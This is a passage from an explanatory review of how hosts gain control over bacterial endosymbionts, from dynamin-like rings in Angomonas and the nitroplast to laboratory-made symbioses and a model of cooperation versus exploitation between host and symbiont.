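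The bacterium's genome has shrunk to 0.8 million DNA letters, and Maurya, Cadena and colleagues report that it has lost most of the genes essential for division. It still has the gene for FtsZ. Bacteria in closely related hosts have similar losses, and none of these bacteria can form a dividing wall by themselves.

In *Host-symbiont interactions in Angomonas deanei include the evolution of a host-derived dynamin ring*, Morales and colleagues (2022) identified host proteins that had taken over control of the bacterium's division. They isolated the bacteria and looked for proteins encoded in the host's nucleus. They then attached fluorescent markers to the candidates and confirmed that seven of them, which they called endosymbiont-targeted proteins (ETPs), collect at particular places on or in the bacterium. ETP9 resembles a dynamin and forms a ring around the place where the bacterium divides.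 ETP7, which resembles enzymes that cut bacterial cell walls, also gathers there, as does ETP2, which doesn't resemble any protein of known function.

ETP9 probably arose when the gene for one of the host's ordinary dynamins duplicated. That dynamin helps mitochondria divide and helps the cell take up material at its surface. *Angomonas* therefore seems to have adapted a protein that already helped divide mitochondria, which were once bacteria, to help divide its symbiont.

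### What happens without the host's ring

In *A nucleus-encoded dynamin-like protein controls endosymbiont division in the trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei* (2025), Maurya, Kröninger and colleagues tested whether the bacterium needs ETP9. They could produce living cells that lacked both copies of the gene only in a strain with no bacterium. When they used short synthetic molecules to stop hosts that had the bacterium from making ETP9, the bacteria grew into long threads. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *How an organelle evolves* (2025) adds that FtsZ marked several division sites along each thread, but the bacteria could not divide at any of them.

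FtsZ can still mark where the bacterium should divide, but the bacterium needs a host protein to finish dividing. Without that protein, the host's cells also become badly distorted.

A second experiment looked at how ETP9 reaches the right place. Maurya, Cadena and colleagues (2025), in *Host-encoded ETP2 is involved in recruiting the dynamin-like protein ETP9*, disrupted both copies of the gene for ETP2 and examined 425 of the resulting cells:

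| State of the cell | Share of cells |
|---|---|
| One normal-looking bacterium | 45% |
| Long, thread-like bacterium in a distorted host | 32% |
| No bacterium | 20% |
| Two nearly separate host cells joined by an undivided bacterium | 3% |

The distorted hosts had several flagella and several kinetoplasts, the dense bodies that contain their mitochondrial DNA, but usually a single enlarged nucleus. The flagella and kinetoplasts had kept multiplying while the cells failed to divide.

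The team obtained only one such mutant line from two attempts, so they needed a separate test. They used synthetic molecules to block ETP2 production in ordinary cells and again saw thread-like bacteria. In a strain without the bacterium, the same treatment did not distort the cells but slowed their growth slightly, possibly as a side effect.

Without ETP2, ETP9 gathered in scattered spots instead of a ring, but ETP2 still formed rings when ETP9 was missing, several of them along each undivided bacterium. FtsZ reached its positions without either protein. This is good evidence that ETP2 helps bring ETP9 to the division site. But ETP2 is not strictly essential, because nearly half of the mutant cells looked normal. The disrupted gene may have produced a shortened version of ETP2 that still worked a little, or ETP9 may sometimes reach the site by itself. Maurya also reduced ETP7 and saw only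 a weak effect on the bacterium's division.

Related species may not use the same system. Maurya, Cadena and colleagues found no ETP2 in *Kentomonas*, another host in the same group, and the *Kentomonas* version of ETP9 has changed so much that it may no longer work as a dynamin. The bacterium inside *Kentomonas* has also lost the ability to form a dividing wall on its own, so the host may have evolved another way to divide it.

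### Does ETP9 set the time of division?

The knockdowns show that the bacterium cannot divide without the host protein ETP9, but not that ETP9's arrival determines when the bacterium divides. ETP9 reaches the division site after FtsZ, at a particular point in the host's cell cycle, which is consistent with the host controlling the timing. A stronger test would be to supply ETP9 earlier or later than usual and see whether the bacterium's division shifts with it.

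In a control experiment, the team reduced the host's tubulin, which kept the host cells from dividing properly. The bacteria went on dividing and piled up in clumps. The host's control over their numbers is therefore limited, since they do not stop dividing just because the host cell fails to split in two. The host's own DNA-containing compartments also accumulated, so the bacteria may be keeping pace with the host's internal cycle.

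### Eleven host proteins

In *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei*, Hammond, Chmelová and colleagues (2026) mapped where thousands of the cell's proteins are. They broke the cells open with nitrogen under pressure and spun the contents at increasing speeds, so that different structures settled out at different stages. Proteins that settled in the same pattern probably came from the same place. The team assigned 430 proteins to the bacterium, and 11 of these came from the host's nuclear genes. Four of the 11 were known ETPs. The team confirmed a fifth, ETP10, with a fluorescent marker, and the other six are still candidates.

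The 11 do not include ETP9, which the bacterium needs to divide, because it is at the bacterium only briefly during division. ETP7 and ETP8 are also missing because the method detected too little of them to locate them reliably. More than 11 host proteins probably act on the bacterium, and the map cannot show what most of them do.

All the ETPs found so far appear to be eukaryotic in origin. *Angomonas* has one known gene from its bacterium in its nucleus, but Hammond and colleagues confirm that the resulting enzyme goes to a compartment other than the bacterium. So the host's control over division did not depend on taking over the bacterium's division genes. The bacterium could probably lose its last essential division genes only once something else could do their job, so some version of the host's ring may have been working while the bacterium could still divide on its own. This supports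 Nowack's suggestion that hosts may begin to control their symbionts before the symbionts need host proteins.

Dependence on the bacterium differs within this species. In 1977 researchers used an antibiotic to remove the bacterium from one strain. That strain can live without it, although Maurya had to add horse serum to its already rich growth medium. Every attempt to remove the bacterium from another strain, PRA-265, has failed, and cells that lose it die. Every known host in the group has some version of ETP9, so it seems a host can evolve this kind of control even if it can survive without its bacterium.

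### Controlling numbers by controlling position

*Novymonas esmeraldas*, a more distant relative of *Angomonas*, carries several bacteria of a different kind in each cell. A host protein called TMP18e controls their position and number, according to *You can go your own way* (Pendlebury, Lukeš and Hammond, 2025). TMP18e is a modified copy of a protein from the membrane around the nucleus, with an extra stretch of about 25 amino acids that directs it to the bacteria instead.

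Zakharova and colleagues showed in 2023 that TMP18e keeps the bacteria near the nucleus while the host is multiplying, which helps both daughter cells inherit some. When they removed the protein, the number of bacteria per cell varied more, and more cells had none. The protein can therefore control how many bacteria each cell receives without controlling how fast they divide. In *Angomonas*, by contrast, the bacterium physically depends on the host's ring to divide. The younger organelles of the amoeba *Paulinella* and the nitrogen-fixing alga *Braarudosphaera* also divide in synchrony with their hosts.

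### Peptides that keep bacteria from multiplying

Some hosts restrain bacteria that still have most of their own division machinery. Grain weevils house the bacterium *Sodalis pierantonius*, which supplies them with amino acids, in special cells called bacteriocytes. The two have probably lived together for less than 30,000 years, and the bacterium's genome is still about 4.5 million DNA letters long, although many of its genes no longer work.

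The weevil's bacteriocytes make an antimicrobial peptide called coleoptericin A. In 2011 Login, Heddi and colleagues found that it enters the bacteria and blocks their division without killing them, so they keep growing and become very long. When the team silenced the gene for the peptide, the bacteria became smaller, as they would if they had started dividing again. They also escaped from the bacteriocytes and spread into other tissues.

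One peptide therefore helps the weevil both limit the bacteria's division and confine them. The experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. The bacteria may have escaped because smaller cells get out more easily, or the peptide may also restrain them in some other way.

The weevil also kills most of its bacteria when it no longer needs them. Vigneron, Heddi and colleagues reported in 2014 that the bacteria multiply rapidly in young adults, which need large amounts of two amino acids to harden their outer shell. Once the shell is finished, DOPA, which the weevil makes from those amino acids, builds up in its body. This causes the weevil to destroy the bacteria in its gut within days and digest their remains. Bacteria in the ovaries survive and pass to the next generation. The gut bacteria had not harmed the weevil, but maintaining them would have continued to use its resources.

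Legumes such as barrel medic, a relative of alfalfa, control their bacteria differently, by making them unable to reproduce. The plant's roots house soil bacteria called rhizobia in small swellings, or nodules, where the bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. The plant's cells make hundreds of nodule-specific cysteine-rich (NCR) peptides and send them into the bacteria. The bacteria then swell and copy their DNA repeatedly without dividing, but they can still supply nitrogen.

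In 2010 Van de Velde, Mergaert and colleagues tested whether the peptides caused this. In a mutant plant that could not deliver them, the bacteria did not undergo the change. When the team engineered another legume, which normally has no NCRs, to produce some of them, its bacteria developed several of the same features. The peptides can kill bacteria outside the plant, so their effect depends on the dose and on the bacterium's defences. Rhizobia without BacA, a protein that helps import such peptides, die soon after they enter the plant's cells. Importing a host's antimicrobial peptides can thus help a bacterium survive, as Wollman's hypothesis about the origin of protein import requires. Similar peptides also occur in much more integrated partnerships. Sørensen and colleagues report that some of the proteins *Paulinella* sends into its photosynthetic compartment resemble NCRs and have antimicrobial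 activity in the laboratory.

A plant can benefit from its rhizobia without sterilising them. Soybean has no NCR peptides, and many of its nodule bacteria can start dividing again after the nodule breaks down. Even in plants that make these peptides, some bacteria in the nodule stay unchanged and can return to the soil.

These cases add to the evidence that host control can come before dependence. Rhizobia can live in soil without a plant, yet barrel medic stops those inside its cells from reproducing. The weevil restrains and kills a bacterium that became its symbiont very recently. Both hosts act directly on bacteria that still have their own means of dividing.

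## Can the change be seen in younger cases or produced in a laboratory?

Biologists cannot determine from mitochondria the order of the steps that turned a bacterium into an organelle. The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes already had mitochondria that imported proteins and had lost most of their genes, and no living lineage preserves an earlier stage. Biologists therefore study younger partnerships. Some bacteria entered their hosts within the past 150 million years or so and have only partly become organelles. Others entered their hosts in a laboratory, where biologists could follow the changes from the start.

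### The chromatophore of *Paulinella*

The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* lives by photosynthesis. Each cell has two large green compartments called chromatophores, which descend from a different cyanobacterium than plastids do. Sørensen and colleagues estimate that chromatophores originated roughly 90 to 140 million years ago. A chromatophore has about 140 times the volume of its free-living relatives, but it still looks more like a cyanobacterium than like a plastid. It divides in step with the amoeba, which passes one chromatophore to the new cell.

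The chromatophore's DNA encodes about 870 proteins, roughly a third of what the original bacterium's DNA encoded. The chromatophore has therefore lost about 1,700 genes, or one every 50,000 to 80,000 years on average. Only about 60 nuclear genes came from the chromatophore. Even if each of them replaced a lost gene, transfer would account for less than 4 per cent of the losses. About 170 other nuclear genes came from other bacteria.

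Early evidence of protein import came from two small photosynthesis proteins, PsaE and PsaK, whose genes are among the few that moved from the chromatophore to the nucleus. Researchers let the amoebae make radioactive proteins while a drug blocked either the bacterial type of ribosome or the eukaryotic type. The results showed that the host's ribosomes make PsaE and PsaK, which then join proteins made by the chromatophore. Researchers later found hundreds of imported proteins, most of them encoded by the host's own genes.

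Proteins enter the chromatophore by a different route from the one they take into mitochondria or plastids. PsaE was found in the Golgi apparatus, where the cell sorts proteins for delivery, so the host probably ships proteins to the chromatophore in small membrane bubbles. Imported proteins longer than 250 amino acids start with a signal of about 200 amino acids, and most lose only the first 50 or so on arrival. Those shorter than 90 have no obvious signal. The antimicrobial activity of some of the short ones, mentioned earlier, may be a side effect of properties that help them cross membranes.

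About a fifth of the long imported proteins probably act on DNA or affect how genes are read. They include an enzyme that copies DNA, and about 20 others resemble proteins that green algae use to regulate their chloroplast genes. The amoeba therefore seems to have gained some control over how the chromatophore's DNA is copied and used, although very few of the chromatophore's genes moved to the nucleus.

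### The nitroplast

All organisms need nitrogen, but most cannot use nitrogen gas. Some bacteria and archaea can "fix" it, or turn it into ammonia. In 1998 the oceanographer Jonathan Zehr found DNA from an unknown nitrogen-fixing cyanobacterium in Pacific seawater, and his group named the organism UCYN-A. Meanwhile, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Scientists discover first nitrogen-fixing organelle*, it took the Japanese palaeontologist Kyoko Hagino more than 300 sampling trips and over a decade to grow a marine alga, *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, which turned out to be UCYN-A's host.

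UCYN-A and its host alga have evolved together for about 91 million years. Each alga has one UCYN-A, which has lost the genes for producing oxygen by photosynthesis and for building sugars from carbon dioxide. It takes carbon compounds from the alga and supplies nitrogen in return.

In 2024 Tyler Coale, Zehr and colleagues argued that UCYN-A is an organelle, and named it the nitroplast. They imaged whole cells in three dimensions using soft X-ray tomography at the Advanced Light Source in California. Before an alga divides, its organelles line up and divide in a fixed sequence. The science journalist Jake Buehler quotes Coale as saying that UCYN-A divides as part of this sequence.

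The team also compared the proteins in isolated UCYN-A with those in the whole alga. More than 350 of the proteins in UCYN-A, about half the total, came from the alga's nuclear genes. Many make up for genes that UCYN-A has lost, including the gene for an enzyme that bacteria use to start building any protein.

Of these host proteins, 62 per cent share an extra stretch at the tail end, which is probably their targeting signal. The team did not find this stretch inside UCYN-A, so the alga or UCYN-A probably cuts it off during import. A ribosome builds the tail of a protein last, so these proteins may already have folded before the cell recognises the signal. Mitochondria and plastids mostly import unfolded proteins with the signal at the front, so *Braarudosphaera* seems to have evolved another way of importing proteins.

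A separate 2024 paper found that the ratio of UCYN-A's size to the alga's is similar across related algae. Zehr pointed out that mitochondria and chloroplasts also scale with their cells. This scaling is weaker evidence of host control than the imported proteins, because the team used a model in which nutrient exchange explained the matching growth. Two partners that feed each other could grow in proportion without either regulating the other.

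Biologists have largely accepted the new name. Oliver Caspari, who has worked on targeting signals, told Buehler that protein import was "the smoking gun". The review *Living together* (2026) also treats the nitroplast as a true organelle. *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* (2024) suggests that two related types of UCYN-A are also nitroplasts, or are becoming them, because they lack the same genes. This argument is reasonable but indirect, since it infers protein import from missing genes.

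The main reason for doubt is that the alga can live without its nitroplast. Sørensen and colleagues report that cultured algae can lose UCYN-A when their water contains nitrogen compounds. *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (= Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont*, a paper from 2021, notes that nobody had managed to grow UCYN-A on its own. UCYN-A therefore seems to depend on the alga much more than the alga depends on it, at least where nitrogen is plentiful. Nitrogen is scarce in much of the open ocean, and an alga without UCYN-A would probably do badly there.

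This doesn't disqualify UCYN-A under Nowack's definition, which depends on whether the compartment needs the host's proteins, not on whether the host needs the compartment. Mitochondria are still considered organelles even though *Monocercomonoides* lost its own. A bigger gap in the 2024 evidence is that the team didn't test the effect of removing an imported protein, as Maurya's team did with ETP9 in *Angomonas*. The images show that UCYN-A divides at the right moment, but not whether the host or UCYN-A controls the timing.

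Newer images suggest that the alga may also regulate access to the nitroplast. *Diel remodeling and cellular integration of the nitroplast* (2026) reports that the nitroplast occupies up to 10 per cent of the cell and touches several other organelles. The ratio of its volume to the chloroplast's stays constant across life stages. The nitroplast still has a four-layer cyanobacterial envelope, surrounded by two more layers from the host. During the day, when the nitroplast fixes nitrogen, gaps open in the host's layers and two kinds of small membrane bubbles gather there.

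The paper interprets these gaps as gates that the alga uses to control what reaches the nitroplast. This is plausible, but the images show only that the gaps appear at the same time as nitrogen fixation, so the nitroplast's own activity could instead be causing them.

### Jeon's amoebae

In 1966 the biologist Kwang Jeon noticed that rod-shaped bacteria had infected one of his laboratory strains of *Amoeba proteus*. Each amoeba contained between 60,000 and 150,000 of them. The infected amoebae grew slowly and starved easily, and many died. Jeon kept the survivors growing. Over the next few years the harm faded, and the number of bacteria settled at around 42,000 per cell.

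By then the amoebae could no longer live without the bacteria. Jeon showed this by moving nuclei between cells. A nucleus from the infected strain could not sustain a cell body from an uninfected amoeba unless he also injected live bacteria. When he deliberately infected other amoebae, they too became dependent after about 200 generations. The bacteria could also live in other strains of amoeba, so they had not become restricted to one host strain.

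Later work from Jeon's laboratory found that the infection shuts down one of the amoeba's genes for an essential enzyme, and that a second amoeba gene makes up for at least part of the loss. What the amoebae need from the bacteria is still not fully clear. The case resembles the scenario in the first section, in which a host loses an ability while carrying a burdensome bacterium and then cannot live without the bacterium. The amoebae came to need an infection that had been killing them, and there is no clear sign that they gained anything from it.

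Jeon's amoebae are the best direct evidence that a harmful infection can become a lasting partnership, and the change happened within a few years. But they are a single case, and Jeon protected the survivors from competition with healthy amoebae. They are also evidence that the host became dependent, whereas the argument from dependence concerns the organism living inside the host.

### Bacteria engineered to live in yeast

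Mehta, Supekova and colleagues (2018), in *Engineering yeast endosymbionts as a step toward the evolution of mitochondria*, tried to build a partnership like the one that produced mitochondria. They paired a yeast mutant that could not respire, and so could not grow on glycerol, with *Escherichia coli* from which they had deleted a gene needed to make thiamine (vitamin B1). The yeast could supply the bacterium with thiamine in return for ATP.

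Ordinary *E. coli* doesn't export ATP, so the team gave it a transporter from a bacterium that lives inside amoebae. They then removed the walls of yeast cells and used a chemical to fuse the cells with the bacteria. This first version mostly failed. The combination became stable only when the bacteria also carried genes from *Chlamydia* for proteins that probably stop a host from digesting the bacteria inside it. With three such genes, the combined cells grew on glycerol for more than 40 doublings, each taking about six hours. Without the ATP transporter, they stopped growing after the first plate.

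In nature, the transporter lets a parasite take ATP from its host. In this experiment it worked in the opposite direction, because the bacterium had plenty of ATP and the yeast had little. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the same reversal could have happened in the ancestor of mitochondria. If an infected host moved to a place where it couldn't make enough ATP but the parasite could, ATP would have flowed to the host through the parasite's transporter. Wang and Wu's energy parasite could then have become useful to its host without any new gene. The experiment shows that the transporter can work this way inside a living cell, but not that the ancestor of mitochondria had one.

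The team also removed other genes from the bacteria, so that some needed the yeast for a second vitamin-like molecule or for an amino acid. These bacteria could live in yeast too. But when the team moved the original combined cells to a rich medium with glucose and no antibiotic, the culture soon contained free *E. coli* as well as yeast. The yeast no longer needed ATP from the bacteria, and the bacteria, which had depended on the yeast from the start, could now live outside it, presumably because the medium contained the missing vitamin.

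Some of the same researchers then tried to imitate the origin of plastids. In *Engineering artificial photosynthetic life-forms through endosymbiosis*, Cournoyer, Altman and colleagues (2022) put the cyanobacterium *Synechococcus elongatus* into the same kind of yeast and grew the combined cells in alternating light and darkness. Yeast alone doubled about twice on glycerol. Yeast with nearly unmodified cyanobacteria doubled about 10 times, and adding the ATP transporter raised this to about 14. The best version also had two of the *Chlamydia* genes and doubled about 20 times. A third *Chlamydia* gene, which had helped in *E. coli*, made the combined cells die out sooner.

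Even the best version then failed, apparently because the yeast had lost its cyanobacteria. The cyanobacteria may have divided too slowly to keep up with the yeast, as one would expect from Zachar and Boza's argument about matching growth rates. In constant darkness the combined cells did no better than yeast alone, so the yeast was living off photosynthesis.

Cournoyer and colleagues had to disable the yeast's respiration so that it would benefit from keeping the cyanobacteria, but the cyanobacteria could live in the yeast before they depended on it for anything essential. The team later deleted a gene so that the cyanobacteria had to get the amino acid methionine from outside. This version also survived four rounds of growth.

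*Introducing carbon assimilation in yeasts using photosynthetic directed endosymbiosis* (2024) reports that cyanobacteria that release sugar let yeast, even standard laboratory yeast, grow with light and carbon dioxide but no supplied sugar or glycerol. Other combinations have gone badly. *Endosymbiotic interactions in the fungal kingdom* (Hernandez-Gonzalez, Arechiga-Carvajal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that normally lives in insects and their relatives. Over 14 days, infected yeast cells developed more mitochondria than usual and died early.

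### Bacteria injected into a fungus

In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024) used a tiny hollow needle to inject bacteria into the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus*. The fungus's cells are under high internal pressure, so the team had to soften the cell wall with enzymes and push the bacteria in at up to 6.5 times atmospheric pressure. They did not make either partner dependent on the other.

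The team first injected *E. coli*, which multiplied quickly in dense clumps. The fungus built cross-walls around them. Some of the sealed compartments burst, but the rest of the fungus kept growing. The team found no *E. coli* in the spores, although their method could detect one infected spore in a million. Giger and colleagues think *E. coli* might have reached the spores if it had grown more slowly or spread out more.

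The team also injected the fungus with *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, a bacterium that lives naturally in other strains of the same species. Those strains cannot make spores without it, but the strain in this experiment had no bacteria and could make spores without them. This time the bacteria spread through the fungus without provoking cross-walls, and a few reached the spores. At first they greatly reduced germination. Only 6.3 per cent of spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 63 per cent of those without.

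A sorting machine then picked out the spores with glowing bacteria, and the team grew only those. After ten rounds, 75 per cent of the spores with bacteria germinated, and a much larger share of all spores contained bacteria. The share of all spores that both contained bacteria and could germinate rose from about 6 in a million to an average of 14 in a hundred.

To find out which partner had changed, the team paired the original version of each with the evolved version of the other. When the evolved fungus carried the original bacteria, 88 per cent of spores germinated, compared with 39 per cent for the original pair. When the original fungus carried the evolved bacteria, 66 per cent germinated, but the results varied widely. Sequencing found nine mutations that had become common in the fungus and none in the bacteria, though it could have missed large rearrangements of DNA. The evolved spores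 also contained fewer bacteria each. The fungus seems to have done most of the adapting, partly by limiting how many bacteria entered each spore.

The partnership still could not last without sorting. When the team stopped, the original pair almost disappeared in one round and the evolved pair in four or five. The bacteria had given the fungus the new ability to produce a toxin that can protect it from predators, but the dishes contained no predators.

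The same laboratory then injected the same strain of fungus with *Ralstonia pickettii*, a bacterium that usually lives outside cells (Gassler, Giger and colleagues, 2025, *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium reveals a shift from antagonism*). The bacterium couldn't enter the fungus without injection, but once inside it doubled every 1.7 hours, about as fast as in laboratory medium. In the first round, between 3 and 11 per cent of spores containing bacteria germinated, compared with about 52 per cent of spores from the uninjected fungus.

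The team sorted spores for up to 20 rounds. At round 10, 1,777 of the fungus's genes, including many defence genes, were active at clearly different levels than in the uninjected strain. By round 20 the number had fallen to 868, and most of the defence genes were close to normal again. Germination had improved, and spores could germinate with about twice as many bacteria inside as in round 2. But the fungus took about 112 minutes to double in size, compared with 98 minutes for the uninjected strain.

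Gassler and colleagues call this a shift towards commensalism, a relationship that benefits one partner without harming the other. That term seems too favourable, because the bacteria still slowed the fungus's growth and made its spores germinate less well. Only one of the three injections went beyond five rounds, so the later changes may not be typical. If they are, this fungus adapted in nearly the opposite way to the one with *Mycetohabitans*, relaxing its defences and tolerating more bacteria without gaining control over them.

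### What came first

The table compares the natural partnerships by age. It also includes the nitrogen-fixing compartments of *Epithemia*, a single-celled alga with a glassy shell. These compartments come from the same group of cyanobacteria as the nitroplast but are much younger.

| Host | Age, millions of years | Symbiont's genome, millions of DNA letters | Host proteins found in or on it | Do any come from its own transferred genes? |
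|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Epithemia* | 12–35 | 2.5–3.0 | 6 | None found |
| *Angomonas* | 40–120 | 0.8 | at least 7 | None found |
| *Braarudosphaera* | about 91 | 1.4 | more than 350 | None found |
| *Paulinella* | 90–140 | about 1 | hundreds | A few |

All four hosts pass their symbionts to their offspring and limit their number. *Epithemia* has between two and 16 compartments per cell, depending on the species and the cell's size. Two of the four hosts do this with only a handful of known host proteins, so inheritance and some control over numbers probably come before large-scale protein import. Gene transfer seems to come late, if it matters at all, because *Braarudosphaera* supplies its symbiont with hundreds of proteins without any known transferred gene.

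This fits the sequence that Nowack suggested, in which the host gains control first and the bacterium comes to need host proteins later. Sørensen and colleagues add that once the host has a general targeting signal, many more proteins can acquire it, and import grows quickly. Coale suggests that import then allows the symbiont's genome to shrink.

Evidence from weevils supports the idea that a host can already have some means of control when a new bacterium enters. The weevils from the previous section restrain a very recent symbiont with a peptide. Antibodies against that peptide also react with a much older symbiont in another weevil, which suggests that weevils were using the peptide on bacteria long before the recent symbiont arrived.

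The sequence is still uncertain because the four cases are separate lineages rather than successive stages of one. *Epithemia* may never develop large-scale import. The age ranges also overlap, and the bacterium in *Angomonas* has the smallest genome of the four but few known host proteins. Researchers may also have missed some proteins, since the *Epithemia* study detected only 6.5 per cent of the host's predicted proteins. Mitochondria and plastids may have followed a different order, with many more transferred genes.

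The laboratory cases cover only the beginning of the change, and in most of them the researchers had to intervene to keep the partners together. Mehta's team made each partner need the other, Cournoyer's team disabled the yeast, and the fungus experiments used a sorting machine to discard every spore without bacteria. Jeon's amoebae are the clearest exception, because their dependence arose without any engineering. A fungus that took in living algae and exchanged carbon and nitrogen with them may be another. Hernandez-Gonzalez and colleagues report that both partners stayed active for at least two months, which is too short to tell whether either would come to need the other.

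The yeast experiments come closest to directly testing the argument from dependence, because the researchers made the bacteria dependent before the host had any special means of controlling them. Dependence alone did not produce host control within 40 doublings, but that is a very short time in evolution, and the team did not select for yeast that regulated its bacteria. Mehta and colleagues later isolated a mutant bacterium that stayed in yeast for more than 120 days, so longer tests are possible.

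## When does selection make a symbiont serve its host instead of exploiting it?

In the yeast experiments, the bacteria depended on their host from the start, but the host gained no special control over them. Evolutionary theory helps explain why dependence may not be enough to make a symbiont serve its host. A symbiont usually competes most closely with the other symbionts in the same host, and it can outcompete them by taking more from the host than they do.

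### Two levels of selection

Suppose a host contains a thousand bacteria that make a vitamin for it, and a mutation makes one of them produce less of it and divide faster. The mutant keeps all the energy it saves, but the harm to the host affects all thousand bacteria equally. Its descendants therefore become more common until they are the only bacteria in that host. This is within-host selection, which favours the symbionts that multiply fastest, whatever the effect on the host.

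Selection also acts among hosts. A host full of mutants is weaker than its neighbours and leaves fewer offspring, so it passes on fewer bacteria. Whether the mutant spreads through the whole population depends on which is stronger, selection within hosts or selection among them.

Being unable to leave the host does not weaken within-host selection, because the mutant's rivals are stuck in the same weakened host. Confinement affects selection among hosts only if the symbiont needs that particular host. *Rickettsia* cannot multiply outside a cell, but it can move between cells and between animals. A parasite like this can ruin its current host and still leave descendants if some of them reach a new one.

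How the need arose also matters, because a symbiont may become essential without ever having benefited its host. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, describes symbionts that became essential by taking over or joining a core host process, which created a new need.

Earlier theory was more optimistic. Law and Dieckmann (1998), in *Symbiosis through exploitation and the merger of lineages in evolution*, summarise the usual argument, which Paul Ewald made in 1987, that a parasite gains little by exploiting its host heavily if its own survival depends partly on the host's. In models from the 1990s, Norio Yamamura found that a parasite that starts with enough vertical transmission would evolve more of it, become less harmful and eventually benefit its host. Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, says that kinship controls conflict among the cells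 of a body, while mutual dependence controls it between the nucleus and organelles.

In *Conflict in the evolution of genomes, cells*, Lachmann (2003) points out that a closer association can also create more conflict. Two partners can conflict over a trait only if both can influence it, and a closer association increases the number of traits that both can influence. Something other than closeness, such as a shared fate, has to reduce the conflict.

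### A model of both levels

Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modelled hosts and symbionts that already cannot live without each other. Each symbiont has many genetic sites, and each site can be in a cooperative or a selfish state. The cooperative state helps the host but puts the symbiont at a disadvantage against others in the same host. Five quantities determine which state selection favours:

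| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of hosts in the population |
| K | Number of symbionts in each host |
| m | Horizontal transfer: the chance, per generation, that a host receives one symbiont from the wider population |
| α | Benefit to the host when its symbionts have one more cooperative site |
| β | Advantage within the host to a symbiont with one more selfish site |

An α of 0.001 means that one more cooperative site gives the host about 0.1 per cent more offspring.

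At both levels, chance can outweigh selection in a small population, as in the burst-upon-drift model of gene transfer. The effectiveness of selection therefore depends on population size multiplied by the advantage. This product is Nα for selection among hosts and Kβ for selection among the symbionts in one host.

Horizontal transfer strengthens selection for selfishness, because a selfish symbiont can then invade and take over other hosts too. Lynch and colleagues found that transfer raises the effective number of competing symbionts from K to 2Nm + K, where Nm is the number of symbionts that move between hosts each generation. Each symbiont that moves adds two to the effective number, so even rare transfer can have a large effect in a large host population.

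The two levels of selection balance when

Nα = β(2Nm + K)

Moving the terms that contain N to one side gives N(α − 2βm) = βK. The tipping point is therefore

N* = βK / (α − 2βm)

If α is greater than 2βm, selection favours cooperative symbionts above a tipping point of N* hosts and selfish ones below it. Otherwise, selection favours selfish symbionts however many hosts there are.

The table gives the tipping point for hosts with 1,000 symbionts each and an α of 0.001:

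| β | m | Tipping point, N* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 1,000 hosts |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 5,000 hosts |
| 0.001 | 0.5 or more | None: symbionts become selfish in any population |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10,000 hosts |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 50,000 hosts |
| 0.01 | 0.05 or more | None: symbionts become selfish in any population |

When the advantage of selfishness inside the host is ten times as large, a tenth as much transfer is enough to rule out cooperation. At a β of 0.01, one incoming symbiont per generation for every 20 hosts is enough.

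The change at the tipping point can be gradual or sudden. If mutations in both directions are equally common, the long-run share of sites in the cooperative state is

e^(2x) / (1 + e^(2x)), where x = Nα − β(2Nm + K)

With no transfer and a β of 0.001, this share is 27 per cent with 500 hosts, 50 per cent with 1,000 and 88 per cent with 2,000. With a β of 0.01, it rises from 2 per cent with 8,000 hosts to 98 per cent with 12,000. Near such a steep threshold, a modest fall in the number of hosts could shift a partnership from cooperation to exploitation, even if the partners still need each other as much as before.

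### Fewer symbionts, less competition

The number of symbionts per host, K, matters as much as the advantage they gain from selfishness. With no transfer and α equal to β, selection favours cooperative symbionts only when the host population is larger than K. Jeon's amoebae had about 42,000 bacteria each, so under these conditions selection would have favoured cooperative bacteria only in a population of more than 42,000 amoebae. *Angomonas* and *Braarudosphaera* have one symbiont per cell, which leaves almost no room for competition inside the host.

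A host that limits its symbionts' numbers therefore saves resources and also weakens the selection that makes symbionts harmful. Dependence alone does not have this second effect. The effect of symbiont numbers also suggests why large animals need other ways to limit competition among their mitochondria. If the 100,000 or more copies of mitochondrial DNA in a human egg all competed on equal terms with the hosts' interests, the tipping point would be higher than the population of many large mammals.

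A symbiont might also affect these numbers. If it made its host's cells larger, each cell could contain more symbionts, and the same food supply might support fewer cells. Both changes would favour exploitation. When Lynch and colleagues let symbiont numbers vary about sixfold with the symbiont's own genes, the average level of selfishness that evolved could differ by up to a factor of two.

### Stalemate and enslavement

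In the full model, hosts can also acquire mutations that extract more from their symbionts, and selection always favours these mutations. The symbionts may evolve to exploit the host at the same time. Suppose selfish symbionts multiply a host's fitness by e^(−0.1), a reduction of about 10 per cent, and the host's own extraction multiplies it by e^(0.1). The two effects cancel exactly, so the host does no better than before, even though host and symbiont have both changed a great deal.

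Lynch and colleagues conclude that many partnerships that look mutually beneficial may be stalemates like this, or even net exploitation by the symbiont. They use the term "enslavement" for the opposite outcome, in which a symbiont evolves to benefit its host at its own expense, and think it requires a narrow combination of conditions.

The range of conditions that favor cooperation depends heavily on transmission. Many single-celled species have populations in the millions, far above most of the tipping points in the table. If their symbionts passed only from parent to offspring, the formula would predict cooperation over a wide range of conditions. The range is much narrower when symbionts sometimes change hosts, when hosts are few or when each host has very many symbionts.

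The model compares a stalemate with a starting point where host and symbiont already depend on each other but have not yet evolved to exploit or help each other further. A stalemate therefore does not mean that the host would have done just as well without the symbiont, and the model cannot show whether the original merger was good for either partner.

In this model, symbionts can exploit their hosts but cannot enslave them, because a host's genes are assumed to affect all the symbionts inside it equally. A host that gives more to its symbionts benefits them all, so none gains an advantage over the others, and the host has fewer offspring as a result. Nothing in the model therefore selects for hosts that serve their symbionts. Lynch and colleagues find it hard to see how anything could select for such hosts, since selection on hosts ultimately determines which symbionts survive.

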